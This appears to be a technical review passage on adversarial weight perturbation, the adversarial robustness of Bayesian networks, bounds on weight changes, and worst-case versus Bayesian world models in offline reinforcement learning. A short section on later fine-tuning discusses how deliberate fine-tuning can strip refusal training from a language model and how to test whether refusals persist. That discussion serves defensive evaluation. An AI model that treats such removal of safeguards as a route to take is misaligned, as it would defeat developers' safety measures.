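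AWP is mainly a remedy for robust overfitting. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. Test accuracy under attack had peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. The loss surface around the weights was flat until then and became steadily sharper afterwards.

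The next table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, first at the best epoch and then at the last. The attack's change to an image is limited to 8/255 per pixel value or 128/255 in total Euclidean length. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

| Data and type of limit | Adversarial training | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, per pixel value | 53.36%, 44.49% | 59.12%, 55.87% |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel value | 27.22%, 20.82% | 30.71%, 30.28% |
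| SVHN, total length | 66.87%, 65.03% | 72.57%, 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, total length | 69.15%, 65.93% | 72.69%, 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, total length | 41.33%, 35.27% | 45.60%, 44.66% |

AWP nearly eliminates the decline in accuracy from the best epoch to the last on the CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, with a limit on the total length of the input change, the decline grows from 1.8 to 4.8 points, although accuracy is still higher with AWP at both epochs. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, AWP raised last-epoch accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a separate run with a smaller γ, it raised best-epoch accuracy only from 52.79% to 55.39%. AWP therefore improves accuracy much less when training stops at the best epoch than when it runs to the last.

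Tests with AutoAttack also show gains of that smaller size. With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy under attack from 52.60% to 54.04% for standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the prediction. For a method that also trains on unlabelled images, the gain was only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%.

Random weight noise did not improve accuracy under attack. Its norm had to equal that of the weights (γ = 1) to raise the loss noticeably, whereas AWP's perturbation did so at γ = 0.005. Noise with γ up to 0.3 left that accuracy almost unchanged, and from 0.6 it made accuracy worse because the network could no longer fit the training data. Li, Tao and colleagues found, however, that random noise achieved a good part of SAM's gain in ordinary accuracy. The choice between random and worst-case perturbation seems to matter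 more when the inputs are also under attack.

Other results resemble those for SAM. Taking five or ten uphill steps in the weights instead of one made almost no difference. Flatness alone also did not ensure high accuracy under attack. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss but lowered accuracy under attack, because accuracy on the attacked training images also fell.

Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a bound on the loss for new data when each weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation α‖θ‖. With 50,000 images, the bound's complexity term falls below 1, the highest possible error rate, only if α is above about 0.013. This calculation uses the standard divergence between the two Gaussians, 1/(2α²), instead of the paper's 1/(2α). In a network with 11 million weights, such noise would be about 42 times as long as the weight vector. No network would remain useful with that much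 noise, so the case for AWP rests on experiments.

### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks?

Averaging over weight samples could protect a network in a different way. An attacker who follows the gradient needs a direction that raises the loss across the sampled networks. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the sampled gradients cancel exactly in an idealised limit.

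The limit requires unlimited data, an unlimited number of weights, complete training and an uninformative prior. In the proof, realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Every fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss gradient there can only point away from the surface. For each such network, there is another with the same outputs on the surface but the opposite gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so they have equal posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

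An image can still be vulnerable to attack when its average gradient is zero. Suppose a posterior contains three equally likely networks for a two-class problem, and all three put the right class ahead by 3 logits. If the attacker changes one pixel by δ, the leads become 3 + 10δ, 3 − 5δ and 3 − 5δ. At δ = 0 the three gradients sum to zero, and the averaged confidence in the right class is 0.95. At δ = 1 the leads are 13, −2 and −2, the averaged confidence is 0.41, and the prediction is wrong. A gradient-based attack that starts at exactly δ = 0 has no slope to follow, but one that starts at δ = 0.1 does.

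Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit and that nobody can check how close they are. In their experiments, they sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method whose samples approach the exact posterior, and attacked images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1. Accuracy was 96.0% under a one-step gradient attack, 97.0% under PGD and 85.0% under random changes of the same size. They took these results as evidence of vanishing gradients, but a gradient attack that does less damage than random noise may itself be failing. A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also reported robustness to attacks that don't use gradients.

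Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code for these experiments and found three errors that weakened the attacks.

The code applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the right class into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into as little as 0.09, which flattens the loss that the attack is meant to increase. Very large logits also caused numerical problems that set many gradients to exactly zero.

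The third error was to average the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose one sampled network gives the right class a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.01. Averaging the separate gradients puts about 50 times as much weight on the second network, which the attack has already fooled, as on the first. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss puts twice as much weight on the first network as on the second.

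After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues measured very different accuracies on MNIST:

| Bayesian method and attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational, one step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

They also trained new networks with HMC, dropout and two variational methods. PGD reduced these networks' accuracy to between 0.4% and 5.2% on MNIST, where it could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, and to between 4.2% and 5.3% on CIFAR-10, where the limit was the usual 8/255. An ordinary 18-layer ResNet had 4.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. They found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller limits either, so the result doesn't depend on an overwhelming attack.

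This shows that the networks people can train in practice are too far from the limit for the theorem's guarantee to hold. It does not refute the theorem, and Feng and colleagues say they do not contest it.

### Confidence under attack

A Bayesian neural network could still be useful under attack if the attack made it uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing clean and attacked images in equal numbers, letting the network reject the images it was least certain about, and averaging its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, it scores 87.5% when it rejects all the attacked images first, 50% when it rejects images at random, and 12.5% when it rejects all the clean images first.

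Under the one-step attack, all the Bayesian networks scored above 60%, so their uncertainty gave some warning. Under PGD, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored between 20% and 23%, even though the attack was designed only to cause wrong answers, not to hide uncertainty. HMC did better than the other methods. Under an attack that targeted both accuracy and uncertainty, it still scored 60% on MNIST, but 41% on FashionMNIST, which has small pictures of clothing.

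These scores measure ranking rather than calibration, but a score near 20% means the network was mostly more certain of its wrong answers on attacked images than of its right answers on clean ones. If accuracy on attacked images were 5% and average confidence were 0.9, for example, ECE would be at least 0.85. A temperature high enough to correct that would make the network severely underconfident on clean images. On this evidence, calibrated robustness does not extend to attacks, regardless of the results on fog and blur.

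An attacker can also change unrelated images to lower a network's uncertainty about them. Feng and colleagues did this with house-number photographs, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 then rejected almost all the real CIFAR-10 images before the altered photographs, with scores of about 15%.

### Bounding the damage from changed weights

So far we have considered changes to the weights only during training, but they can also change afterwards. Engineers round them to save memory and energy, memory faults alter individual bits, and analogue chips store them imprecisely. In these cases weight perturbation is the actual threat, so training against it should have the best chance of working.

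In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) bound how much changing each weight by at most ε can reduce the margin, the difference between the logits of two classes. They consider plain networks of fully connected layers.

Suppose only the weights in layer N change. Each unit in that layer then moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, do not enlarge the change. Each later layer multiplies it by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its rows. In the final layer, the margin between classes i and j changes by at most

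ε × ‖z‖₁ × (product of the largest row sums) × ‖w_i − w_j‖₁,

where z is the input to layer N, w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights for the two classes, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If every layer can change, the bound adds up one such term per layer, with z recomputed for enlarged weights.

The bound grows quickly with depth. For example, if only the first layer of a four-layer network changes, with ε = 0.001 and inputs that sum to 100, each unit in that layer can move by 0.1. If the largest row sum is 5 in each of the next two layers, the change can reach 2.5. If the final-layer weights for the two classes differ by 4 in total, the margin can change by 10. The bound would not guarantee a prediction with a margin of 3, even though no weight moved by more than 0.001. The true worst case is usually much milder, because the bound assumes that every layer amplifies the change as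 much as it can.

Tsai and colleagues use the bound as a training penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (largest possible margin change) + μ × (sum of the layers' largest row and column sums).

The last term comes from their bound on the error on new data, which also contains a product of these sums. The method doesn't need to search for a damaging perturbation. Each epoch took about 31% longer than in ordinary training, whereas SAM takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

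They compared it with ordinary training and with naive adversarial weight training, which runs PGD on the weights and trains against the result. All the networks had four layers and classified MNIST digits. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack on the weights of the finished network:

| Largest change per weight | Ordinary | Naive adversarial | Tsai and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 10% | 80.3% |
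| 0.005 | 19.0% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 10% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 12% | 39.6% |

Naive adversarial training failed. Even under the smallest change, the network's accuracy was 10% on ten classes, which is no better than guessing, so it had probably learned nothing. Tsai and colleagues argue that the minimisation and maximisation are hard to combine because both act on the weights, but SAM and AWP combine them without trouble.

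The size of the perturbation is a more likely explanation. The naive method let each of the network's 110,912 weights move by up to 0.01 during training, so the whole perturbation could reach a length of 3.3. That is 67 times SAM's default radius, in a network about a hundredth the size of an 18-layer ResNet. AWP also stopped helping when its perturbations became too large. A fairer test would have tuned the training radius or increased it gradually.

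The results for their own method also need some caution, because accuracy hardly falls between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, although the attacker can move every weight twice as far. The attack may have stalled, as the early attacks on Bayesian networks did. Feng and colleagues recommend increasing the limit until the network breaks to detect such failures, and the same check would be useful for attacks on weights.

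On CIFAR-10, the penalty made a small convolutional network more robust to weight attacks but substantially lowered its normal accuracy. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 58.7%, which fell to 13.1% when an attack could change each weight by 0.001. With one setting of the penalty, accuracy was 47.3% without an attack and 36.8% under the same attack, but it fell to 16.5% at ε = 0.0025.

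### Rounding, faults and analogue noise

Rounding, or quantisation, changes nearly every weight by a limited amount, which is the kind of change the bound describes. When Tsai and colleagues stored weights with 2 bits instead of 32, accuracy fell by 85.1 percentage points for networks trained in the ordinary way and by 28.7 points for those trained with their loss.

The bound probably doesn't explain this directly, because two bits allow only four values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.3 to 0.3, rounding can move a weight by 0.1, ten times the change used in training. Tsai and colleagues also found that their loss concentrates the weights closer to zero. A narrower range puts the four values closer together, so rounding does less damage. If that is the main cause, ordinary penalties on large weights might provide some of the benefit.

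Memory faults are different because they can change a few weights enormously. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit shifts the value by half the full range. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.05 into about 10³⁷. Training methods that limit perturbations to a small ball don't cover changes this large. Clipping stored weights to their normal range or using error-correcting memory is more direct. Tolerance to weight changes becomes useful again once the values are clipped. Tsai and colleagues cite work in which networks that tolerate random bit errors could save energy by running at lower voltage.

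For analogue chips, the choice between average and worst-case training depends on where the errors come from. Independent errors act like random noise, while errors aligned with the steepest direction of the loss act like the worst case. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights and one steep direction, the worst-case perturbation raised the loss about 900 times as much as random noise of the same length.

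Independent manufacturing errors will almost never combine to produce the worst-case change, so training with random noise suits them. But heat or ageing can shift many stored values together, making the errors correlated. A network trained with independent noise could pass a test on thousands of simulated chips and still fail when the temperature changes. It would be better to train with noise that has the measured correlations, and to reserve a worst-case search for systems in which even a rare failure is unacceptable.

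### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also changes stored weights, and it can undo earlier training. A developer might train a language model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge, and someone else might later fine-tune it on other data. Perturbing the weights during the first round of training seems a natural way to make its effects last, since this would keep the loss on the desired behaviour low in a region around the weights.

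One problem with this idea is that fine-tuning can move the weights much farther than SAM's radius. If it changes each of 7 billion weights by only 0.0001, the total change has a Euclidean length of 8.4, about 170 times SAM's default radius of 0.05. Low loss within that radius does not guarantee low loss so much farther away.

Flattening the loss can still delay the damage. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss rises by r after a distance of √(2r/λ), so cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles the distance needed for the same damage. But someone who wants to remove the behaviour can fine-tune the model for longer, taking thousands of steps and choosing a new direction each time, whereas SAM's adversary takes one step of fixed length.

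Refusals are easier to preserve under harmless fine-tuning than under fine-tuning meant to remove them. Training a model to summarise legal documents, for example, may not move the weights in directions that affect refusals, and a flatter loss tolerates larger accidental changes. Tests of persistence should therefore measure accidental and deliberate fine-tuning separately. They should also vary the learning rate and the number of steps, because a behaviour that survives 50 steps may disappear after 500.

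## Planning with learned models: worst case against Bayesian averaging

A network used for planning affects its own later inputs, because the plan determines which situations come up, whereas a classifier's answers usually have no such effect. In offline reinforcement learning, a dataset records transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A network called a world model learns to predict r and s′ from s and a. A policy, which chooses the actions, then trains inside this model without interacting with the real environment. Its goal is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards after each reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

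Training the policy creates its own distribution shift. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5, but a policy that picks that action will receive 0. The errors average out over all the actions, but the policy picks the action with the largest positive error. Real models are least accurate where data are scarce, so a policy trained to maximize predicted returns tends to choose actions there.

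Model errors also accumulate over time. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) consider a model whose transition probabilities are everywhere within ε of the true ones. Its predicted return can be wrong by up to a constant times ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, but the return can't exceed 100 if no reward exceeds 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is well below 0.01.

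### Policy or model as leader

Rajeswaran and colleagues treat learning as a game between the policy and the model. The policy maximises its return in the model, and the model minimises its prediction error on data the policy collects in the real environment. The model is not an adversary. Either player can be the Stackelberg leader.

If the policy leads, each round fits the model closely to the latest data and then changes the policy a little, so the model stays accurate for the policy's current behaviour. If the model leads, each round fully optimises the policy for the current model and then changes the model a little, in practice by training briefly on all the data so far. This makes the model accurate over a wider range of situations.

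Both versions learned four simulated robot tasks steadily. Learning was much slower when both players took small simultaneous steps, and unstable when both switched straight to their best replies. When the researchers changed the length of a robot arm during training, the version led by the policy recovered faster because it gave little weight to outdated data. When they moved the arm's targets instead, the version led by the model recovered faster.

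This approach relies on new data to correct the model in the states the policy visits. Offline learning collects no new data, so the policy needs some other protection against the model's errors.

### RAMBO: an adversarial world model

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains the policy against an adversarial model. The policy maximises its return under the worst model in a set. The set contains every model whose predictions on the recorded data are close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Where there are no data, the adversarial model may predict anything.

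In practice, the limit becomes a penalty. If φ are the model's weights and V(φ) is the policy's return in the model, the model minimises

λV(φ) − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions.

This is a worst-case weight perturbation, but the fit to the data limits it instead of a radius ρ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit seven networks to the data and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
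2. Starting from recorded states, simulate two or five steps with the current policy.
3. Train the policy on an equal mix of recorded and simulated transitions.
4. Simulate again, and update the networks' weights to lower the loss above.
5. Return to step 2.

The gradient of V in step 4 is the average of

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) × ∇ log(probability of r and s′),

where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s. Suppose an action leads to outcomes worth 10 and 0 with equal probability, so Q is 5. The bracket is +5 for the good outcome and −5 for the bad one, so lowering V makes the bad outcome more likely. If the data contain this action, the likelihood term pushes back.

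Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a benchmark that includes 12 datasets from three simulated robots that run, hop and walk. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for the best other method they tested and 57.9 for RAMBO without the adversary. But they chose the best of three settings for each dataset by running the policies in the true environment, and on four of the 12 datasets the best setting used no adversary (λ = 0). When they chose settings without using the true environment, the average was 65.5.

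Later methods have surpassed these scores. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists averages of 80.0 for MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises uncertain predictions, and 83.6 for VIPO, from 2025. RAMBO's lead was doubtful even in 2022, because the comparison left out EDAC, a 2021 method without a world model that averages 76.0. MOPO, an early method that also penalises uncertainty, averaged 34.5 in RAMBO's comparison but 70.3 in the 2025 list. Tuning and implementation may therefore matter as much as the choice between an adversary and a penalty.

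### Anticipating the adversary

RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, holding the other fixed each time. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the worst model depends on the policy. In their method, ROMBRL, the policy's gradient includes a term for how the worst-case model changes with the policy. The model must stay within an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the best-fitting model on the recorded data.

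By Danskin's theorem, this term would be zero if the model's response were exact, so any benefit must come from correcting for an inexact response, as with SALT. In an ablation on one walking dataset, the full method clearly beat alternating updates. A simpler version, which did not account for changes in the penalty for leaving the allowed set, was only slightly better than alternating updates.

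ROMBRL's main advantage appears when the environment is noisy. Chen and colleagues added random noise to each change of state, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change. These are averages over nine D4RL datasets:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

Training against a worst-case model seems to help against random noise too, though RAMBO's results show that it does not always do so. The competing methods' noise-free scores come from a public repository, so part of each drop in score may be due to differences between training runs.

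### Two models and two actions

The Bayesian alternative maximises the average return over the models that fit the data. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a familiar route or a shortcut that nobody has recorded. Two models fit the data equally well. In one the shortcut is clear, and in the other it is partly blocked.

| Action | Return if clear | Return if blocked | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
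| Familiar route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 12 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The worst case favours the familiar route, and the average favours the shortcut.

The Bayesian choice can be wrong if the assumed probabilities are wrong. The shortcut is the better choice if the probability that it is clear is above 0.3. If the robot assumes 0.5 but the correct probability is 0.2, it takes a shortcut that is worth only 4 and loses 1 per trip on average.

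The worst case ignores these probabilities but depends on which models are in the set. If the set also includes a third model, however unlikely, in which the familiar route returns 0 and the shortcut returns 7, the worst case is 0 for the familiar route and 2 for the shortcut. The cautious robot then switches to the shortcut.

The case for averaging is stronger when the robot can learn during use. Over ten trips, it could try the shortcut once and keep using it only if it is clear. It would earn 120 if the shortcut is clear and 2 + 9 × 5 = 47 if it is blocked, compared with 50 for always taking the familiar route. A worst-case planner would still choose the familiar route, because trying the shortcut could earn 3 less. A planner that averages would try the shortcut whenever the probability that it is clear exceeds about 4%.

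Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with two slot machines, one of which was missing from the data. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always played the familiar machine. The Bayesian agent tried the unfamiliar machine first. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar machine was worse and much more when that machine was better.

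### Averaging over a hundred models

NEUBAY, the method that Ni and colleagues built on this idea, trains 100 networks and treats each as an equally likely world. It picks one network at random for each simulated run and keeps it throughout. Averaging the networks' predictions instead can produce an outcome that no network predicts. If half the networks predict that a robot will pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average prediction has it hitting the pillar. The policy maximises its average return over the runs, and it receives the full history of each run so that it can learn to work out which world it is in.

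NEUBAY has no penalty or adversary to prevent overestimated returns, so it uses long simulations instead. A simulation of H steps estimates the return as the simulated rewards plus γᴴ times an estimate of the return after those steps. This last estimate is the part most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, overestimating it by 10 adds 9.5 to the total in a 5-step simulation but only 0.8 in a 256-step one.

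Long simulations give the model's errors more time to grow, so NEUBAY stops a run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also normalises the activations inside each network, which keeps the predicted states from growing without limit. On most tasks, the longest quarter of runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL robot datasets, well above RAMBO but below VIPO. It set a record on 7 of the 33 datasets Ni and colleagues tried, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. As was done for RAMBO, they tuned NEUBAY's settings for each dataset in the true environment, which a user of offline learning would want to avoid.

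### Coverage, horizon and model error

NEUBAY's results varied with the quality of the recorded behaviour and with how much of the environment the data covered:

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This mostly fits the shortcut example. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it gives poor results, and trying something new can do better. When the data are narrow, the hundred networks are more likely to be wrong in the same way, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. But Ni and colleagues present this grouping along with the results, so it needs testing on new datasets. Pessimism also doesn't guarantee success with good data. Most competing methods beat RAMBO on the three D4RL datasets that include expert behaviour.

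The two approaches need different horizons. RAMBO simulates at most five steps. When Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY stop each simulated run at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, its runs became shorter and its D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Averaging without a penalty therefore needs a model that stays reliable over many steps.

The fairest comparison between averaging and caution adds an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. The average D4RL score was 80.4 with a small penalty and 57.4 with the largest. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison somewhat favours averaging, because the other settings had been tuned without a penalty, and a penalty is only a soft version of the worst case. Still, the results suggest that a little caution barely lowers the average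 score and sometimes prevents a failure.

Ensemble size had a larger effect than a small penalty did. With 5 networks instead of 100, the average fell to 65.9. Much of NEUBAY's success therefore depends on how well it does the averaging.

Some model errors make both approaches perform poorly. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, RAMBO averaged 11.2, compared with 63.0 for IQL, which has no world model. NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best method with a world model. Collisions with walls are hard to predict, and the robot receives a reward only at the goal.

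The real environment may also change after recording, for example when a motor wears out. More data from the old environment make a Bayesian average more certain only about that environment. A worst-case set can include a margin for such changes, and Chen and colleagues found that the best ε depends on the size of the disturbance. They did not test NEUBAY, but they compared RAMBO with BAMCTS, a Bayesian planner that also penalises uncertainty, in noisy simulations of a fusion reactor. The average tracking error was 168 for RAMBO and 166 for BAMCTS, with spreads of more than 80 across three runs, so neither was clearly better. ROMBRL's error was 47.

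### Calibration of the learned models

The main comparisons of RAMBO, ROMBRL and NEUBAY report returns, which depend on the policy as well as the world model. None of them measures the model's calibration. A badly calibrated model can still lead to a good policy if its errors do not change which action looks best.

Ni and colleagues come closest, finding on one dataset a rank correlation of 0.80 between the networks' disagreement and the error accumulated in a simulation. This correlation would be the same if every disagreement were ten times larger. A good ranking is enough for deciding when to stop a simulation, because NEUBAY compares each disagreement with those on the recorded data. But averaging returns also requires the right amount of disagreement, as the shortcut example shows.

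A model that predicts continuous quantities, such as a joint's position, is calibrated when 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% intervals. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planning needs this property. They report that recalibrating the model consistently improved planning, and that their agent matched the best performance of the time on a simulated running task with half the data. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds calibration to worst-case training by tuning one number to minimise the expected calibration error (ECE) of a five-member ensemble. Both methods suit agents that keep collecting data, because new data can reveal when a model has become miscalibrated.

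Offline planning is difficult because the recorded data do not show what happens in the states the new policy reaches. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) checks its world model before training the policies, using the negative log-likelihood averaged over the posterior. This is a proper score, but it tests the model only on states and actions in the dataset. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), a paper on safe exploration, describes guaranteed calibration under distribution shift as an open question and uses an ensemble as a practical substitute.

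A direct test would run the finished policy in the real environment and count how often the outcomes fall inside the model's intervals. In the example with 100 actions, the model's intervals could contain the true value for 90% of actions and still almost always miss it for the action the policy chose.
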